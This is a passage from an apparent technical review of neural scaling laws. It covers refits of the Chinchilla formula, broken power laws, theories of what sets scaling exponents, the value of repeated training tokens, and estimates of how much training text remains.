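They also tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result, because Lourie and colleagues judged a law mainly by how well it predicted loss, while Pearce and Song looked at the split between model size and data that it implied. Two laws can predict almost the same loss and still imply very different model sizes, because near the optimum a change in model size barely affects the loss. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, hardly changed the allocation exponent in the 2024 reproduction but cut the error of Lourie and colleagues' loss predictions by 98%.

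### The formula itself

The corrections so far kept Chinchilla's formula and changed what went into it. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the formula. Because it adds a term for size to a term for data, it implies that extra parameters are worth the same however much data the model sees. In their measurements, extra parameters helped more when there was more data. They raise the sum to a power k:

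L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. On two large sets of training runs, the best k was between 0.31 and 0.45.

To imitate how developers use these laws, the researchers grouped one set of runs by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs that used the most compute at each of 14 ratios, and fitted the laws to the rest. The table shows the average error in the predicted loss.

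| Law | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% |
| Formula with k | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% |
| Separate power law at each ratio | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% |

The Chinchilla formula did worst in the middle band, which contains the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla study made standard. For a model with Chinchilla's proportions of reducible and irreducible loss, a 3.47% error would correspond to a difference in compute of roughly five to seven times, and a 0.77% error to a difference of about 1.5 times.

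In a second test, the formula failed in a different place. Videau and colleagues fitted it to a full grid of model sizes and data amounts, and it was accurate in the middle but failed at the corners, where a large model had little data or a small one had a great deal. Where the formula fails therefore depends on which runs are used to fit it, and a low average error does not guarantee accuracy in the range a developer cares about.

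The formula probably did not cause the errors of 2022. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k came out much closer to 1, and the new law performed about as well as the old one. Still, the rule of equal growth now looks less universal. On one of the two new sets of runs, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, while on the other the fitted law implies that it rises. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the architecture.

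### An unchanged law, measured differently

The allocation exponent changed between 2020 and 2022 because of an estimation error, not a break in how transformers scale. Porian and colleagues obtained both exponents with the same code and data by changing only the method. Pearce and Song got the correct exponent, 0.49, from networks about 300 times smaller than the largest in the 2020 study, so better measurement could have removed the error at the time without bigger models.

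The allocation exponent does change with scale if embedding parameters are left out of the count, as they were in 2020. Using the refitted values, Pearce and Song's algebra puts the exponent at 0.76 for very small models and 0.51 for very large ones. The 2020 team measured a real slope, but it held only for small models and only with their way of counting. Anyone who had followed the same quantity to larger scales would have seen a break caused only by how parameters were counted.

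Forecasters can fairly reply that the revisions mostly concerned how to allocate compute, and that loss itself stayed predictable. There is good evidence for this. In the step-by-step reproduction, the 2020 method overstated the loss of small models and understated their compute. These errors nearly cancelled, so the corrections barely changed the curve of best loss against compute. With tuned settings, that curve also predicted the loss of a new 901-million-parameter model, though its training used only about three times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. In the *Skaling* test, a simple power law at a fixed ratio had an average error of 1%. Even the loss exponents can be roughly reconciled. When Pearce and Song applied the 2020 method to curves generated from Chinchilla's formula, the exponents fell from 0.155 and 0.178 to 0.066 and 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues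 had measured before adjusting for batch size.

The reply works for forecasts of the next model or two, but much less well for forecasts a decade ahead. The 2020 law has no floor on loss, so it predicts an 11% fall in total loss for ten times Chinchilla's compute. The original Chinchilla fit predicts a 3.5% fall, and the refit predicts 2.7%. All three describe small models well, but their predictions differ more with each further tenfold increase in compute.

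## Fitting curves whose exponent changes: broken power laws

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 give each input a single exponent that applies at every scale. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formula in which the exponent can change. On log-log axes it gives straight segments joined by smooth bends, a shape astrophysicists already used for their data. In tests it usually predicted larger runs better than the older formulas. However, it cannot predict a sharp break far beyond the largest run, so anticipating one requires some theory of what sets the exponent.

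### The formula

With E for the floor and A for the height of the curve, as in the earlier formulas, the version with one break is:

L(x) = E + A·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here x is the input that grows, such as compute, model size or training data.

| Constant | What it sets |
|---|---|
| c₀ | Exponent before the break |
| c₁ | Change in the exponent at the break |
| d₁ | Value of x at which the break occurs |
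| f₁ | Width of the bend (a small value makes it sharp) |

Each further break multiplies the reducible part by another bracketed factor with its own c, d and f, so there are three more constants to estimate. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor.

Far below the break, x/d₁ is tiny, so the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. Far above it, the bracket behaves like (x/d₁)^(−c₁), because f₁ cancels, and the exponent is c₀ + c₁. After a second break the exponent is c₀ + c₁ + c₂, and so on. Progress is faster after a break if that break's c is positive and slower if it is negative.

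Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the exponent drops from 0.05 to 0.025 at a thousand times the compute of the largest pilot run. If x is compute in multiples of that run, then c₀ = 0.05, c₁ = −0.025 and d₁ = 1,000. Setting A to 0.25 and f₁ to 1 gives these values:

| Compute (multiples of largest pilot run) | Reducible loss without a break | Reducible loss with the break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
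| 10^3 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| 10^6 | 0.125 | 0.149 |
| 10^9 | 0.089 | 0.125 |

Halving the reducible loss now takes nine orders of magnitude of compute instead of six.

At the break, the exponent is always halfway between the old and new values, here 0.0375. With f₁ = 0.2, nearly all of the change happens within one order of magnitude of compute. With f₁ = 3, the bend is so wide that it is hard to distinguish from steady drift, because the exponent is already down to 0.042 at a tenth of the break's compute and is still 0.027 at a thousand times the break's compute.

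*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), which reports the slope between neighbouring sizes of small image-recognition networks, may show such a bend. In one family, the slope fell steadily from 0.23 below 100,000 parameters to 0.10 near 5 million, although the steep end is based on only two or three points. In another, it fell from 0.44 to 0.08 and rose to 0.23 among the smallest networks, then declined to 0.006. Slopes between neighbouring sizes are probably too noisy to locate a break on their own.

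### Tests on larger runs

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four older ones on a public benchmark of scaling measurements. They fitted each formula to results from smaller training sets and scored its predictions for larger ones. The table shows how often each formula was the most accurate.

| Formula | 72 image tasks | 20 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 3% | 10% |
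| Power law with a floor | 4% | 5% |
| Power law with a floor and a delayed start | 10% | 10% |
| Power law between chance level and a floor | 14% | 0% |
| Broken power law | 69% | 75% |

The margins behind these win rates varied a great deal. For one large network learning to classify ImageNet photographs from ten examples per class, the power law with a floor was off by about 13% and the broken law by 0.7%. But on the pretraining loss of five language models, the power law with a floor was never off by more than 0.17%. The broken law was the best of the five formulas for three of those models, with errors of up to 0.10%. So the evidence for adding breaks is much stronger for test scores than for loss, at least over the range of data the benchmark covers.

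Extra constants can also make predictions worse. On Caltech101, a small image dataset, the broken power law was off by about 21% for one network, compared with about 13% for a pure power law. A formula that includes the simpler one as a special case can always match the fitted points at least as well, but it won't necessarily predict better beyond them.

Most of these tests extend the curve by modest factors. Caballero and colleagues also report accurate predictions of task performance at more than ten times the scale of the largest fitted run, and in one case at more than 100,000 times. These extrapolations cover a range comparable to that of a long-range forecast, but they succeeded because no further sharp break occurred within it.

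### Double descent and arithmetic

In double descent, a model's test error falls as the model grows, then rises, then falls again. The rise typically comes around the size at which the model can only just fit all its training examples. None of the four older formulas can describe this because each one can only fall or only rise. The broken law needs two breaks to describe it. For example, an exponent of 0.3 could change by −0.5 to −0.2, making the error rise, and then change by +0.5 back to 0.3. Caballero and colleagues fitted such a curve to translation transformers of increasing width, and it predicted the error of wider models held out from the fit.

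In a harder test, the team trained a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 examples, and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each point. The error fell slowly at first, then much faster after a sharp break at about 415 examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately, but only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break.

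The researchers then asked whether more runs would have helped. They repeated the exercise with noise-free points generated from the fitted formula, as if they had averaged an unlimited number of runs. The fit needed points up to about 415 examples, about 40% fewer than before, but the points before the break were still not enough to predict it.

### Flexibility and missing evidence

With enough segments, a broken power law can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to existing data is weak evidence that the formula is right. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that few breaks are usually needed and that the formula also predicts points not used in the fit. They choose the number of breaks in the standard way, by holding the largest few runs out of the fit and checking which version predicts them best.

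Even a curve with one break has six constants, so fitting it can require a lot of data. In one set of tests, the team used published results for eight sizes of GPT-3, fitting the curve to the seven smaller models and predicting the largest. Seven points are only one more than the number of constants, which leaves little data to check the fit. The predictions were accurate on some tasks, but the team says that many others would need considerably more points because results vary too much from run to run. They add that organisations with less compute may therefore have less foresight than large companies.

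In the worked example, the distant break leaves little evidence in the pilot runs. With f₁ = 1, the break a thousandfold away raises the reducible loss of the largest pilot run by 0.000006. With f₁ = 3, the bend is much wider, but the increase is still only 0.002. This larger increase is less than the 0.003 difference between the three curves with different floors in the earlier example, and adjusting the exponent would account for most of it.

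Caballero and colleagues concede that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. Points from before an old, sharp break can also be useless for prediction, and the team sometimes discards them. Those earlier points are useful when only one measured point lies past the break, since one point cannot determine a slope. A forecaster who wants to allow for later breaks must estimate their probability by other means, such as Bayesian extrapolation.

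### Several inputs at once

Where a break occurs in one input can depend on another input. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate, all varying together. With two inputs, a break is a line across the plane of possible runs. The team calls the general version a hyperbreak. For model size N and data D, it lies where N^p·D^q equals a constant. If p and q are equal, doubling the data halves the model size at which the break occurs. A forecaster who saw the break at one model size could therefore be wrong about where it occurs with a different amount of data.

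The formula includes a separate limit for each input that can hold performance back. It also has terms that raise the error when a model overfits (learns its training examples too specifically) or when a setting such as the learning rate is too high.

This formula is even more flexible than its predecessor, so the researchers tested whether flexibility explained its accuracy. They compared it with three simplified versions that can approximate the same curves given enough breaks. The full version predicted held-out runs most accurately on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The next-best version was most accurate on five image tasks and one language task. Since the simplified versions were equally flexible, the advantage came from how the full version combines its terms. This is a better answer than the 2022 paper could give to the objection that a flexible enough formula can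 fit any curve.

The Chinchilla formula was not the best on any task. On losses from the original Chinchilla experiments, its predictions for held-out runs were off by about 1.7%, while the new formula's were off by 0.4%. This agrees with the *Skaling* result that adding separate terms for model size and data misses part of how they interact.

The same work shows that a simpler formula for a bend, a sum of power laws, rules out an increase in the exponent before anyone looks at the data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), for example, fits language-model loss with a floor plus two power laws in compute. The steeper term dominates at small scales and the shallower one at large scales, so the curve can flatten but never steepen. The Chinchilla formula has the same property when developers keep tokens per parameter constant. Model size and data then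 each grow with the square root of compute, and with the 2022 values the exponent falls from 0.17 towards 0.14.

The formula is still limited in what it can predict. In a test with artificial data, a network had to learn whether four particular bits out of 40 contained an even or odd number of ones. Its loss barely moved for the first few hundred training steps. The formula predicted the later fall, but only when some of the fitted runs lay close enough to each hyperbreak.

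### Prediction without a fixed formula

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the formula with NeuNeu, a neural network with 19.5 million parameters trained on data from 144 public training runs. Those runs covered six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and 24 training datasets. NeuNeu forecasts a new run's remaining test scores from the scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens.

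Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual logistic curve. The broken power law, another baseline, did worse than the logistic curve on six of the ten test suites reported separately. Both formulas received the model's true future loss, an advantage NeuNeu did not have. NeuNeu was also more accurate than the formulas on new model families, which included models of up to 12 billion parameters and one that is not a pure transformer. The formulas' errors there were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models.

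About 90% of NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic curve came from using a flexible predictor and the history of scores, and the rest came from the token probabilities. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores.

The gain is of limited use to a long-range forecaster, because going from 20% of a run to its end is only a fivefold increase in training, and the developer has already chosen the model and data. NeuNeu also gives no exponent to extrapolate. It can detect a bend if similar ones appeared in the runs it was trained on, but its good record on those models is weak evidence that it could predict a kind of bend that no public run has shown.

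### How data and model size limit each other

Curve fitting describes a break after it appears, but with a theory of the exponent, researchers could predict which changes in data or training should cause one. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) distinguished two scaling regimes.

The variance-limited regime applies when one input stays fixed and the other grows far past it. If a developer keeps the same training data and makes the network ever wider, the network's predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network, and the remaining gap in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. If the model is fixed and the dataset size D grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D. Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 1 across several architectures and datasets. Although the exponent is high, the loss soon stops improving because it approaches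 a plateau set by the fixed input.

The resolution-limited regime applies when the other input is plentiful. Bahri and colleagues treat the data as points in a space with d independent directions of variation. More training examples bring the nearest example closer to any new case, but halving that distance takes 2^d times as many. The exponent is therefore proportional to 1/d, and for smooth problems it is often about 4/d. Data with 40 directions of variation would give an exponent of 0.10. The measured exponents matched 4/d closely on artificial data with a known d, but less clearly on real images.

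They also changed real datasets to see what affected the exponent. Grouping the 100 categories of an image collection into broader ones changed the error but had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding random noise to the images affected the exponent strongly. On this account, an exponent should stay the same while the inputs keep the same structure, even if the task changes, and it should change when developers switch to a different kind of data. The exponent also depends on architecture, since it rose with network width up to a point.

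*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the resolution-limited regime the better guide as long as developers keep increasing both data and model size. The variance-limited regime would become relevant if data ran short. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds that in simple linear models the two regimes apply at the same time, rather than one after the other. The scarce input has the resolution-limited exponent, and the plentiful one has an exponent of 1. An exponent can therefore change just because a different input has become scarce.

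*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) uses the theory to diagnose what limited its models of molecules. Their scaling exponents were about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, which suggests that data was the bottleneck. By the 4/d rule, the data varied in at least seven or so directions.

### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most often used. A model that has learned the first n quanta still incurs extra loss when it needs a rarer one. If the k-th most common quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), adding up the frequencies of the unlearned quanta gives a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α).

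If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size and the exponent for size is α. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a minimum number of examples of each skill. Rarer skills then require more data, which lowers the exponent to α/(α + 1). The loss falls smoothly because it averages over many skills, even if the model learns each one suddenly. The team confirmed this on an artificial problem made of 500 tasks whose frequencies they set.

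There is much less evidence from real language models. Across the six smallest of seven Pythia models, loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit the line, and the team left it out. That could be a peculiarity of one model or the start of a different exponent, and one point is not enough to tell which. The team then sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. The theory implies that group sizes fall with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24.

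Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in that slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with their theory but also with many other exponents. Taken at face value, a slope of −1.24 would imply an exponent of 0.24, almost three times the one they measured from the losses. They also found that performance on most tokens improves at several model sizes, which may mean that a prediction depends on several skills at once or that the skills are not discrete.

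If the account is right, the exponent stays constant only while skill frequencies follow a single power law. It should change when a model reaches a part of the list where the frequencies fall faster or more slowly, or when developers change how often those skills appear in the training data.

Skill frequencies alone may not determine the exponent. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) examines a model in which skills are learned strictly one after another, like falling dominoes. With the same frequencies, loss in this model falls as fast with training steps as with parameters, whereas the quantization model implies a slower fall with steps. The domino model seems closer to published results, although the paper does not claim that it fully describes them. A training method that changed how a network acquires skills could therefore change the exponent even if the data stayed the same.

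### Exponents from the statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent for training data from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. Its unpredictability above the floor falls as n^(−γ), where n is the context length. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which it does as n^(−β).

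A model can use a distant token only if its training data shows the link above random noise. With D training tokens, the noise is proportional to 1/√D, so the greatest useful distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, what it still loses depends on the text further back. Substituting the distance into the first relation gives:

reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

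The team measured γ and β on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by AI, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained small transformers on different amounts of each dataset and fitted the exponent to the resulting losses.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Agreement with trained models | Fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points overlap the prediction | Fits to all 8 points overlap the prediction |

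This is a stronger test than matching a curve after the fact, because the team did not adjust γ or β to fit the loss exponent. However, the two measurements still depend partly on trained models. The team could not count every long passage, so it estimated γ from the losses that well-trained models achieved at different context lengths. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is mainly a property of the text.

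The theory also gives specific reasons for a break. On WikiText, the links between tokens weaken with distance according to a broken power law, and the calculation uses only the part up to about 32 tokens. With more data, a model could use text beyond that distance, where β is different, and the model's scaling exponent should change. The exponent falls if links fade faster there and could rise if they fade more slowly. The predicted law should also fail once the useful distance approaches the longest context the model can read, and it should not apply to networks that learn slowly within that useful distance.

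In these experiments, the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of more than 100,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism limits frontier models.

They expect many deep architectures to share the same exponent on a given dataset and to differ only in the height of their curves. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and proposes that the data also changes only the height. It derives an exponent of 1/3 for imperfect training from the softmax, the function that turns a network's output into probabilities. Cagnetta and colleagues note that *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also found power laws in models trained on random walks, where the data has no obvious power law of its own.

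If *Neural Scaling Universality* is right, a forecaster could keep one exponent for decades and study only the constants. The paper presents this as a hypothesis not yet fully verified. The different exponents for TinyStories and WikiText are only weak evidence against it, because the predicted gap of 0.044 is about one and a half times its standard error. Those exponents also describe models with ample training and limited data, while the value of 1/3 applies to models with too little training. The compute saving from Chen and colleagues' design seems to grow with scale, which would be a clearer counterexample if larger runs confirmed it.

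## When training data runs short

Chinchilla's data term, B/D^β, assumes that every training token is new to the model. Once developers run out of new text, they can increase D only by repeating old text, and the model learns less from each further pass. A law fitted on fresh data then predicts too low a loss, however well it described the original runs. The size of the error depends on how many passes developers make, how they train, and how much of the world's text they consider usable.

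### The value of a repeated token

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this problem. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over samples of web text. In one comparison, every model had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 178 billion tokens in total. A model trained on 44 billion unique tokens, repeated four times, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained entirely on unique tokens.

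To extend the Chinchilla formula, they replaced D with the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. The formula assumes that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and R\* sets how slowly the value declines. D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed when R is small, and levels off at U(1 + R\*) as R grows. A fit to 182 of the runs gave R\* ≈ 15.4, so D′ cannot exceed about 16.4 times U, however often the text is repeated.

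For a model with 50 billion parameters and a stock of one trillion unique tokens, the study's fitted constants give a data term of 1488/D′^0.353. The table compares this term with the prediction of a law that counts repeated tokens as new. The last column gives, for each row, the slope of the data term on log-log axes.

| Passes | Equivalent fresh tokens | Data term if all tokens were fresh | Data term with repetition | Local exponent with repetition |
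|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 trillion | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3.7 trillion | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 10.6 trillion | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 15.2 trillion | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 16.4 trillion | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

The exponent falls gradually, with most of the decline after the fourth pass. At 40 passes the total loss is 1.990, only about half a percent above the 1.981 predicted for fresh data. But the error in the estimated data requirement has no limit. This model would need 25 trillion fresh tokens to reach a loss of 1.985, and according to the formula it could never get there by repeating one trillion.

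Muennighoff and colleagues found meaningful gains from up to about 16 passes over the training data, and they call repetition worthless by 40. If the number of tokens developers need triples each year, four passes over a fixed stock of data cover 1.3 years of growth and 16 passes cover 2.5.

### Repetition that raises the loss

In this formula, extra passes over the data can fail to lower loss but never raise it, though in the experiments they sometimes did. For example, loss rose partway through training in models given 44 passes. Before fitting the formula, Muennighoff and colleagues excluded the runs they identified as harmed by too many passes or parameters. They argued that a developer could avoid this harm by stopping early or using a smaller model. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss starts to rise after too many repeats.

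Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with model size relative to unique data. On their own multi-pass runs, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. They also used three scaling laws to choose models for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, then trained those models. For their own law, they used a version of the penalty with more fitted constants.

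| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| With overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The 2023 study had advised developers to use most extra compute for more passes over the data rather than more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the Chinchilla constants in the study's formula. Those constants came from another team's runs and explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's own single-pass models. Refitted constants explained 99%, and the 2023 formula also favours larger models and fewer passes when it uses them.

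The 2026 study does not quite settle the matter, because Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice with about 300 times the compute of that study's largest test. They used 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP and 25 billion unique tokens. Their recommended model had 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule suggested and reached a loss of 2.359, compared with 2.376 for the model that followed the rule.

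In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens without fitted formulas. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated text and found how much fresh text gave the same loss. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The penalty from repetition rose almost in proportion to R·N/U, the same quantity that Lovelace and colleagues use.

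Where the comparison was possible, about a quarter of the runs that repeated their training text ended with a higher loss than a single pass over it. For a stock of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, more compute makes the model worse, however developers divide it between parameters and passes within the range tested.

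The position of this limit depends on the training method. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 59 passes were best for a 146-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens, about ten times as many. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their one-constant penalty to the 2023 runs, the constant, P, was 0.003, compared with 0.023 in their own runs. They also reduced their own P by about 70% with stronger weight decay, which discourages memorization by shrinking a model's parameters slightly at each training step.

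Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the best weight decay for a fixed dataset was 30 times the usual setting. With it, loss fell as a power law in model size, towards a floor set by the dataset. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) describes a similar recovery in models that predict forces between atoms, where heavy repetition broke the power law and altering the examples between passes restored it. A forecaster who sees a curve flatten on repeated data should therefore check the training recipe before blaming the data.

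### How much text is left

Estimates of when training text will run out have moved later. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Epoch AI was revising its dates and expected enough public text for another five or six years. Epoch AI's director said online text was growing about 7% a year, while the amount used for training was growing 200% a year.

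The current estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), which puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they heavily overtrained their models, training them on far more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Developers overtrain because smaller models are cheaper to run.

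Epoch AI's 90% interval for the stock of text runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If use triples every year, the high end would run out only about two years after the low end. The estimate already accounts for text quality and repeated passes over the data, so forecasters who multiply it by four for repetition count the same benefit twice.

For most languages, the limit comes much sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that around 100 million tokens of text remain after filtering for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

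The size of the stock also depends on how strictly developers filter it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A standard filtered version, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens. The next table gives the compute needed to train a single model once on each stock, at 20 tokens per parameter (the ratio from Chinchilla) and at 600 (the ratio from DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model).

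| Stock of text | Tokens | At 20 tokens per parameter | At 600 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Common Crawl collection | 240 trillion | 2 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's effective stock | 300 trillion | 3 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^26 |

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is far above the compute limit in the table's first row, but a compute-optimal run could still grow more than fiftyfold before it used up the data in the last row. A forecast of a data limit therefore depends more on the choice of filter and the degree of overtraining than on the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate.

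### Lower-quality text and synthetic text

Developers can postpone the limit by filtering less. To test the effect, Mohri and colleagues drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions. Small models did better on filtered text. But on the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

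The amount of training needed before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text rises quickly with the size of the sample. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass over a 670-million-token sample, three over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over a 10-billion-token sample. Extending the trend to the whole collection, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will outperform text from a standard filter at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs, or nearly five years away if compute grows fivefold a year. The prediction is a big extrapolation, since the full collection is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample.

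*Introspective X Training* (2026) found signs of the same problem at a much smaller scale. Models trained only on the best-rated tier of text got worse on two benchmarks past about 10^21 FLOP, apparently because they had used up the text in that tier. Keeping the lower tiers and labelling every document with its quality worked better throughout. A strict filter can lower the loss curve at small scale but make it flatten earlier, so a developer relying on a pilot study could easily choose the wrong data for a large run.

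Other kinds of text can also help make up for a shortage of training data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their training text with Python code without reducing average scores on language tasks. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) notes that researchers have used synthetic data (text generated by a model) instead of repeating existing data.

The effect of synthetic data on a long forecast depends on how the value of each token changes as more are added. If a synthetic token were always worth a quarter of a fresh one, the data term under the 2023 constants would eventually be about 63% above the fresh-data curve and fall with the same exponent. If each new batch adds less than the one before, the curve will flatten as it does with repetition. Mohri and colleagues think synthetic data could raise the compute at which unfiltered text works better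 than filtered text, or could replace low-quality text altogether if that text helps mainly by preventing overfitting.

### Better data and the slope of the curve

The case for optimism about data rests on Patel and Han's small-model experiments, which found a 12.0-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset to represent each year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens) to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. Because losses on different datasets are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

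Multiplying the two gains gives the earlier figure of 1.9-fold a year. But when Patel and Han measured the improvements jointly, they got 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. In the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.05 and compute growing fivefold a year, the lower rate lengthens the time to halve the reducible loss from 6.2 years to 6.7.

Patel and Han doubt that the data gain carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its text carefully, while a large one may do better with as much text as possible. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that developers would have to make dozens of passes over it, and Patel and Han expect that to work worse than using more text of lower average quality. In their own small runs, the Pile, a broad collection from 22 sources, did worse than OpenWebText, but they expect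 its larger size to put it ahead in bigger runs. They also think the small runs understate the value of the recipes, which may have mattered most by making very large runs possible.

Even if the gain carries over, a 12-fold saving at one level of compute could mean either that the whole curve has shifted or that it has become steeper. There is some evidence that it has become steeper. Lovelace and colleagues fitted single-pass scaling laws to FineWeb, a filtered web dataset, and to FineWeb-Edu, a more strictly filtered version. Their values of α and β imply a compute exponent of 0.176 for FineWeb and 0.203 for FineWeb-Edu, so halving the reducible loss would take about 31 times as much compute on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 51 times on FineWeb. However, the fitted loss floor also fell, from 1.84 to 1.69, and a small error in either floor could account for much of the difference in exponents.

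On a pessimistic reading, these gains came from a finite supply. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, and they acknowledge that developers can improve a fixed collection only so far by selecting from it. They did not test synthetic data or newly collected text, and they say that if the gains from synthetic data proved limited, pretraining progress would lose its main driver and stall.

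Better data selection may well have lowered the curve since 2019, even if a shortage of text later flattens it. A forecaster who extends the 1.57-fold yearly gain assumes that datasets will keep improving as they did in those six years. If recipes kept improving at their measured 1.24-fold a year but datasets did not improve, halving the reducible loss would take 7.6 years instead of 6.7, not counting any further delay from repeated text.

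## When the architecture changes: LSTMs and transformers

Patel and Han used small models to measure their 3.7-fold saving from better training recipes. The saving would be larger for frontier models if the newer recipes also had a better exponent. The best evidence that a new method can raise the exponent comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which began in 2017.

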